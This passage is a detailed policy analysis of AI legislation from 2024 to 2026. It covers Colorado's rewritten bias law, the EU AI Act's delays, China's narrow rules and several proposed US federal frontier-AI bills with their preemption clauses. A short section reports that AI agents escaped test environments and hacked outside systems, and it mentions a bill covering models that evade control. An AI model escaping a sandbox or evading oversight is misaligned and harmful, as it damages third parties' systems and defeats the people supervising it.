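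EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* lists six privacy and AI bills that Newsom vetoed in the same session. That October he rejected SB 7, another of McNerney's bills, which would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. He also vetoed AB 93, which would have required data centres to report their water use. These two bills closely resemble the bias rule and the energy-reporting rule, and he vetoed them even though he had recently signed SB 53. Having just approved one AI law may even make it easier for a governor to reject others without looking indifferent to the subject.

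Narrow bills have had a modest chance of passing across the United States. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports that governors signed 219 AI bills in 2025, or 21% of those that were active. Curl and Rozenshtein found a success rate of under one in eight for the same year, probably because they defined an AI bill differently. Most of the successes came in states without frontier laws. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes legislators who gave up on broad bills because governors had vetoed or obstructed them, then introduced targeted ones on subjects such as chatbots and employment.

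### Colorado passes a broad law and replaces it

Colorado went further than any other state in regulating discrimination by AI. Its 2024 law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that made or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They also had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' likely effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

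Colorado legislators could not agree on a revision in the regular session of 2025, so in a special session that August they postponed the law to June 30, 2026. The next spring, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the department's intervention the Trump administration's first step in court to limit state power over AI. The state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and a federal magistrate judge approved the pause.

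Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. From January 2027, a company that uses automated technology to influence an important decision must tell people so. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the technology's part in it. That person can also correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, where commercially reasonable. A person rejected by biased software would learn more than before, but the law would not require anyone to test the software for bias.

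Colorado corrected its AI law two years after passing it, while the federal laws on chemicals, tobacco and online platforms took 22 to 40 years to change. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate approved the final version by 34 to 1 and the House approved the bill by 57 to 6, all within 12 days of its introduction. The votes followed nearly two years of negotiation. Conditions for a correction were also unusually good, because one party controlled the legislature and the governorship, and the 2024 law had never taken effect, so few companies had spent enough on compliance to want to keep it.

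Whether the change repaired the law or gutted it depends on what one wanted from it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticizes legislators for removing many important safety and testing requirements. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time". The case is evidence against the claim that early laws are always hard to change. But it gives little encouragement to people who hope to pass a weak law and strengthen it later, since the easy correction to this law was to loosen its requirements.

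The first law saved lawmakers some work on its replacement. The new law kept the distinction between companies that develop a system and those that use it, and it still relied on the attorney general to enforce the rules and write further ones. In October 2026 the attorney general's office held a single rulemaking for the new law and a separate 2026 law on chatbots, so the two narrow laws shared a regulator's set-up costs. The US Chamber of Commerce still objected that several draft provisions went beyond the statutes and that companies needed at least another year (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

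Other technology bills failed in Colorado that year. The Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* lists three government surveillance bills that legislators postponed indefinitely, including one on location records from licence plate readers. Colorado had passed a narrow law before its broad one, limiting unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms in 2021. The broad law's 2026 replacement generally treats insurers that follow the 2021 law as compliant.

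The law firm Akerman contrasts Illinois's law, which requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, with Colorado's first law, which tried to dictate what their models should say or do. This difference may explain why frontier laws have fared better. A bias rule is closer to Colorado's approach because it sets an expectation about outcomes, so it would face constitutional and political objections that SB 53 and SB 315 avoided. Having one of those laws in force would not answer those objections.

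### The European Union's single act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate AI according to how people use it. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the act became law in 2024. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants. Makers of such software must check their data for possible bias. Developers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy use.

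Europe thus passed the frontier law and much of the bias rule in one vote, so it did not need a second law for that part of the bias rule. But the duties on hiring software are not yet enforceable. They were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several technology laws, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

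If the new date holds, the EU will have taken six years and eight months to go from the Commission's proposal to enforceable rules on hiring software. New York City took about three years and five months from the introduction of its bill to enforcement. The comparison is rough because the EU act covers 27 countries and far more than hiring, but delays to a broad law can also delay the narrow rules inside it.

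The same amendments added a narrow ban on AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The Commission's November proposal had not included this ban. In January 2026 the public was outraged after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, and the negotiators agreed on the ban about four months later. They could add it to the act's existing list of forbidden practices, with penalties and enforcement already in place. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to what the first-step view predicts, which is that a legislature will quickly amend a broad AI law to deal with a new and specific harm.

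However, MultiState reports that Minnesota also banned "nudification" technology in 2026. Minnesota had no frontier law to amend. Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act about 11 months after its introduction. Bans on such images seem to be popular with or without a broad law. The EU's ban also moved quickly because it was part of a bill that governments urgently wanted in order to postpone the high-risk duties before they took effect in August. The broad law gave legislators an opportunity to add a rule mainly because they were weakening other parts of it.

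A more ambitious companion law failed. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In early 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and a revised law on defective products already covered the problem. American business groups had used the same kind of argument against the ban on genetic discrimination. The AI Act made that argument more persuasive in Europe.

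The EU required data centres to report their energy use through energy law rather than AI law. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, which became law before the AI Act, applies this requirement to operators of data centres with a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Energy officials already had the expertise and legal powers, so the rule did not need an AI regulator, as the shared-cost model predicts.

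### Old words and new incidents in Europe

During 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, a problem the AI Act's drafters did not have in mind. According to Reuters, citing Bloomberg, the Commission planned in early December to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August 2026 the act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market and impose fines. If it can use those powers in these cases, the EU will be able to respond without passing a new law.

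It may not be able to, because the act generally excludes research, testing and development carried out before a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. The counterargument is that an exemption for testing should not cover harm outside the test, especially if the company is already selling the model. No court has settled the question.

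The reporting rules raise a similar doubt. Developers of the most capable models must tell the EU's AI Office about "serious incidents". The Institute for Law & AI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported its agent's breach of an Australian government system. The institute thinks uncertainty about which incidents count may be part of the reason, and recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose.

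California and New York, which wrote their laws later, dealt with part of this problem by requiring developers' safety frameworks to cover models that companies use only internally. By then, lawmakers could see how companies used their most capable models before release. A later frontier law in one place may therefore make up for a gap in an earlier one elsewhere, even if the earlier one is unchanged.

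### China's sequence of narrow rules

China started with narrow rules. In March 2022, rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, took effect for algorithms that recommend content. They created a registry in which companies whose services can influence public opinion must describe their algorithms. In November 2022 the regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-made text, images and sound, which required labels and use of the same registry. Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023, requiring a security assessment as well as registration. Further labelling rules took effect in September 2025.

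By the time the regulator turned to chatbots, it already had a filing system and officials who knew how to run it. Definitions and procedures had accumulated, which is consistent with the first-step view, but they came from narrow rules rather than a broad AI law. Companies had also learned what the regulator wanted to see in a filing, which probably made each new duty easier to adjust to.

Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, treats China's deep synthesis rules as evidence that early rules on AI quickly become obsolete. The rules came out five days before ChatGPT, and the regulator then had to write new ones using the more familiar term "generative AI". But the deep synthesis rules already covered generated text and dialogue. The regulator kept them in force and took less than nine months to add the new measures.

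China's regulator could move that fast because it was making administrative rules under existing broad statutes, especially the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, and the data and privacy laws of 2021. China's narrow AI rules, like California's hiring regulations, therefore followed broad laws that were about something other than AI. The regulator also faced no opposition party in a legislature and little risk that a court would strike down its rules. A US agency with the same statutes would have been slower and more likely to lose in court.

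China has found it harder to pass a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. That October, the national legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI that covers both support for research and better monitoring of risks. Having several narrow rules had not made the broad law easy to pass, and may have made it less necessary, because officials could already deal with most new products through the regulator.

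### How little three frontier laws can prove

SB 53 was the only American frontier AI law in force by December 2026, and it had been in force for 11 months. RAISE and most of SB 315 take effect in January 2027. That has left little time for regulators to gain experience or for auditors to become a lobby.

Even if the first-step view were true, the record might provide only weak evidence for it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a bias rule has a 15% chance of passing each year in a state without a frontier law, and a frontier law doubles this to 30%. In three states with frontier laws, the chance that at least one passes the rule within a year is 66%. If the frontier laws made no difference, it would still be 39%. Seeing at least one state pass the rule would therefore be less than twice as likely if the first-step view were true than if the frontier laws had no effect.

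A researcher would need about 120 years of observations from states with frontier laws, and as many from states without them, to detect a doubling of this size four times out of five with the usual 5% test. Three states with frontier laws would take 40 years to provide their 120 years of observations. If ten more states passed such laws, it would take about nine years. Even these estimates assume that the states are otherwise alike and decide independently, but California, New York and Illinois are large Democratic states with similarly worded laws and many of the same lobbyists.

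New York's use of SB 53's exact wording is better evidence of influence than timing is, because a general change in public opinion could not explain the identical wording. The copying shows that SB 53 saved New York some drafting, but not that it won the later law any votes. Evidence about votes would have to be something like a legislator who opposed SB 53 but later supported a rule on AI in hiring because the state already had a system for supervising AI.

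New York's new office will allow a more direct test from 2027, since it can add transparency requirements without going back to the legislature. If it does so faster than California's legislature amends SB 53, delegating that power will have made a difference. But those requirements would apply only to frontier developers. A New York rule on hiring software would have to come from the legislature, the city council or an agency with power over employment.

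## What the federal AI bills of 2026 would mean for later rules

Between June and December 2026, members of Congress published five versions of a broad law on frontier AI. All five would put a regulator in or under the Commerce Department, but they differ in what that regulator could do later and in what they would leave to the states. Because the sponsors were writing about the same companies over the same period, comparing the texts is a fairly good way to see how much a broad law's effect on later rules depends on its drafting.

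In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Leicht reported in *A Moving Target*. The moratorium would have displaced most state AI laws, with almost no federal rules to replace them. After that vote, anyone who wanted Congress to limit the states had to offer federal rules in return.

### From the Great American AI Act to the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made such an offer on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) gives the fullest account of its rules on catastrophic risk. The draft would have moved the Center for AI Standards and Innovation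 (CAISI) out of a federal standards institute and made it a regulator. It authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, though Congress would still have had to approve the money each year. CAISI and the Commerce Department could have made rules on the safety documents that developers publish and on licensing private auditors to assess them.

In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It exempted laws of general applicability and rules on what happens after a company deploys a model. The draft also covered many other subjects, including the energy efficiency of data centres, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

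Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced only the part on frontier models, as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and lists the subjects on which that official may make rules, including the minimum content of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors and the format of reports. Large developers would pay fees to cover the cost of a register, but the bill provides no other funding. It has no expiry date.

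The July bill also narrowed the preemption to three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage it, and incident reports. Its savings clause preserves generally applicable laws, state rules on the use of AI (including civil rights laws), rules to protect children, and rules on what state governments buy. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

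Trahan later revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. That week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs' office (2026) had announced an outline of "sweeping" legislation two weeks earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three bills but does not discuss funding or expiry dates.

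| Bill | Regulator | Main powers | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | CAISI, as a separate agency | Rules on safety documents and private auditors | Displaces laws "specifically regulating" model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The same, plus emergency orders by the Secretary | Displaces developers' duties on three subjects, with no end date |
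| FRONTIER Act, revised | A new regulator in Commerce | Private evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | Approval before any advanced model's release, using private evaluators | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | CAISI, with the Commerce Secretary | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and limits on the growth of capabilities | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

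### Hiring bias and energy use under each bill

The regulator in the July FRONTIER Act could not issue the bias rule for hiring software, because the bill covers only catastrophic risk, which does not include wrongly rejecting job applicants. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

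The June draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A regulator could therefore have tried to add up many small harms, but hiring bias still would not have qualified.

MONITOR would give its regulator more leverage, because a company that needs approval has a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions, much as drug companies do with the FDA. But the regulator would probably lose in court if it refused to approve a model for ranking women below men, unless the act named discrimination as a ground for refusal. The SAFE draft might help some rejected job applicants even without a rule on hiring. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and an applicant could argue that a biased ranking is such an action, though a court might well disagree.

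The energy-reporting rule fares slightly better under these bills. The July FRONTIER Act's register would record each large developer's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its electricity use, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no general power to ask for more. That makes even the limited version of the rule, which would use power data to find undeclared training runs, hard to defend. The SAFE draft is more promising because it would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on the "inputs" to frontier development. CAISI could hardly check such a limit without knowing how much computing power a company uses, and electricity records are one way to estimate that.

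A state's power to pass the bias rule would depend much more on which bill became law. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a state could make employers test their hiring software, because the savings clause expressly protects civil rights laws on the use of AI. A duty on the software's vendor is a little less certain. The clause protects such laws only if they place no duties on developers concerning the "development, training, evaluation, or release" of a model, and the bill counts almost anyone who builds an AI model as a developer. The vendor rule should survive anyway, because bias testing falls outside the three preempted subjects, but a vendor could still argue that the bill preempts it.

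Lawyers disagree about how many state laws the June draft would preempt. DLA Piper expected many to remain unaffected, including those on companion chatbots. Bullock thinks courts would look at what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that a California ban on selling certain pork in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. On that reasoning, a state law would enter the area reserved for federal law if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train or test a model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which requires far less of companies than a bias test would.

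| Bill | Could the regulator issue the bias rule? | Could it issue the energy rule? | Could a state pass them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | No | Probably not under its catastrophic-risk powers | Energy probably; bias doubtful for three years, especially for vendors |
| FRONTIER Act, July | No | Almost certainly not | Yes, with slight doubt about vendors |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Yes |
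| MONITOR Act | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Unlikely | Perhaps, to enforce limits on inputs | Yes |

Whichever bill it passed first, Congress could give hiring bias to the EEOC and energy reporting to the Energy Department, so it would not need a new agency for either. The FRONTIER Act's system for licensing auditors is probably the most useful part for a bias rule to borrow. The bill provides for rules on conflicts of interest, grounds for revoking a licence and a secure way to submit confidential reports. New York City's audit law for hiring software would benefit from all of these. Congress could copy them into a bias law, but it would have to license different auditors.

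### Later frontier rules that the July bill would have blocked

The July FRONTIER Act would have restricted states most on the kind of frontier rules they have been adding. If it had been in force a year earlier, Illinois could not have added its audit requirement. Yet Congress has learned a lot from the states. Bullock notes that some of the June draft's transparency provisions came almost word for word from California's SB 53. Preemption would have cut off further state experiments just as federal officials were starting to write their own rules.

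All three preempted subjects concern information about risk. As worded, the bill would have stopped a state from making developers publish their test results, but not from making them monitor models during training, a requirement OpenAI asked California to adopt. A state could apparently also have banned the release of dangerous models, as New York's original bill would have done. Developers would surely have argued that such a ban conflicted with the federal system of emergency orders, and they might have won.

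Timing was another problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that preemption would begin at once while the auditing market took years to develop. It also pointed out that the preemption had no sunset clause. Large developers would have had a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the regulator would have had 180 days to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In the meantime, state duties could have lapsed before federal duties replaced them. The 1976 chemicals law avoided such gaps by making preemption wait for federal rules.

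The size of the gap would have depended on what "new" means in the bill, which forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations". The think tank Foundation for American Innovation describes the federal framework as taking precedence over new state laws. SB 53 would have stayed in force if "new" means passed after the federal act, but parts of it could have become unenforceable if "new" means duties beyond those in federal law. Congress could settle this by defining the word. Otherwise, companies and states could spend years in court over it.

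The July text would also have made some later federal rules harder to adopt. The Under Secretary could have raised the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers, but lowering them to cover more developers would have required a new act of Congress. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency, even though such advances are mostly a reason to lower the computing threshold.

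Another clause would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to this section. Companies would gain a clear procedure and a hearing. But if the drafters of a later statute forgot to mention the section, their regulator might have no power to act.

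The bill would also create a new interest group of licensed auditors, whom the largest developers would have to hire. It would protect these auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The auditors might lobby for more auditing, which would help a later rule on, say, the cybersecurity of models. They would have less reason to support a switch to the SAFE draft's government evaluators, who would take over part of their business. If Congress chose private auditors first, government testing could be harder to adopt later, even if it worked better.

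### Leicht and Bullock on capacity and preemption

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thought in mid-2025 that nobody knew enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively. One of his examples was the EU's AI Act, whose rules on general-purpose models were added late and relied on thresholds for training computation. Developers then began to get better results by letting models compute for longer when answering, which training thresholds do not measure. Leicht worried that a premature law could "calcify misguided barriers" and use up political capital.

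He wanted governments to take some action without waiting for certainty. He favoured transparency rules, outside evaluations and a more capable state, since these would be useful however the technology developed. He was less keen on laws that take effect only once AI reaches some measured level of ability, because companies could manipulate the measurements and legislators would get little credit for a law that did nothing for years. He also doubted that small proposals attract political champions, because a politician who calls AI the biggest risk in history needs to offer a solution of matching size.

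In June 2026 Leicht argued that a federal law would build the capacity to enforce later ones, but conceded that the Great American AI Act's preemption would stop some bills on other harms. He had already listed government capacity among the things worth building early in 2025. The draft act would make later federal rules easier to enforce but block some state rules for three years.

Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, agrees about capacity and adds that the federal government would have to do most of the work if AI turned out to threaten national security. Even if the Commerce Department began badly, the law would provide what he calls the "statutory bones" of oversight, which officials could use once they had more political support. As an example of what happens without such a law, he cites June 12, when the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from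 using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw public access altogether. The government had no procedure designed for such a case, and Anthropic did not get a hearing.

The incident also weakens the argument a little, because the government restricted a frontier model without any AI statute. A statute might have made its decision more careful and easier to defend in court, but the government evidently did not need one to act quickly. The case for capacity is stronger for continuing work, such as licensing auditors or checking their reports.

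Bullock nevertheless concluded that Congress should not pass the June draft as written. His main concern was future state laws. As AI becomes more capable, he expects states to pass rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026, and the draft would have blocked those on model development. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so the country might have been left with a federal framework that was good in 2026 but later inadequate. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that displaced only state rules on those subjects.

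The draft's three-year limit partly addresses this. If a state has a 15% chance of passing a given rule each year, the invented figure used earlier, it would have a 39% chance of passing the rule within three years without a ban. A three-year ban would remove that chance, but the state could try again afterward. The expiry date would also give companies a reason to ask Congress for a new law, so Congress would probably take up the subject again. But it could extend the ban, as it did with cigarette advertising when it replaced an expiring clause with a broader, permanent one. The July FRONTIER Act would block far fewer state laws than the June draft, but would block them indefinitely.

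### The case for uniform and light rules

There is a good argument for a single national standard. Developers usually offer the same frontier model nationwide and cannot sensibly train a different one for each state, so they may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. That would give that state's legislators influence over people who cannot vote for them. Complying with fifty sets of reporting deadlines and definitions would also cost money without necessarily making anyone safer.

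Bullock's criticism of state laws supports this argument, although he opposes broad preemption. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. xAI could comply with California's SB 53 by publishing a brief, general safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to make it provide as much detail as its competitors do. A federal agency with experienced rule-writers and nationwide jurisdiction could probably do better at both writing audit rules and getting developers to publish detailed frameworks.

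Light regulation also has advantages for a technology that changes quickly. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". The July FRONTIER Act would instead leave the choice of tests to auditors. To get a licence, auditors would have to explain how their methods would keep up with new models, and the regulator would have to revoke it if those methods became obsolete. This is a reasonable answer to the one-shot view, because Congress would not have to predict which tests will matter in five years.

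These arguments support a federal law more strongly than they support preemption. California, New York and Illinois have copied so much text from one another that developers do not yet face very different frontier laws. Rules on hiring and chatbots vary much more, but the July bill would have left most of those to the states. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed. States would have less reason to exceed a good minimum. If it were weak, companies would have to put up with some differences between states until Congress improved it.

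### After the November elections

Congress passed none of these bills before the elections. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Every unfinished bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

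Hashim and colleagues say Democrats will then control Congress. Democratic control should help the bills reach a vote, but most legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate. Of the three latest bills, only the SAFE draft had any Republican sponsors, and it had one.

A veto by President Trump is also a real possibility, because the latest bills would do the opposite of what the White House recommended in its March framework on both preemption and a new regulator. In June the White House was also sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Congress would need two thirds of those voting in each chamber to override a veto.

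The administration has since changed its approach. By December a White House group called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The 1962 drug law likewise made existing practice compulsory. But a president who can already pressure companies informally may not want a statute with deadlines, hearings and judicial review.

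Delay would matter even if a bill passed. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it were enacted in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, when the next president takes office. The new president's appointees might then decide how, or whether, to use the new powers.

Some people who want strict rules fear that Congress will pass a weak bill instead. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation later. Safety advocates who usually want Congress to act early can therefore make the one-shot argument when they dislike the bill on offer.

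So far, waiting has produced better proposals for people who wanted to protect state laws. The 2025 moratorium included almost nothing in return for preemption, the June draft combined three years of preemption with a new regulator, and the December bills included a regulator without displacing stronger state laws. In the pass-or-wait model, the law Congress might eventually pass has become more valuable to these people, but its chance of passing may not have risen. Meanwhile, the country has had no federal regulator gaining experience.

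The December bills may also change once their sponsors need more votes. The White House and many Republicans have wanted preemption more than anything else from a federal AI law, so it is the obvious concession for Democrats to offer in exchange for the president's signature. A late bargain like the one that broadened ERISA's preemption clause could create a regulator for Congress to build on, but stop states from adding to their own AI laws.
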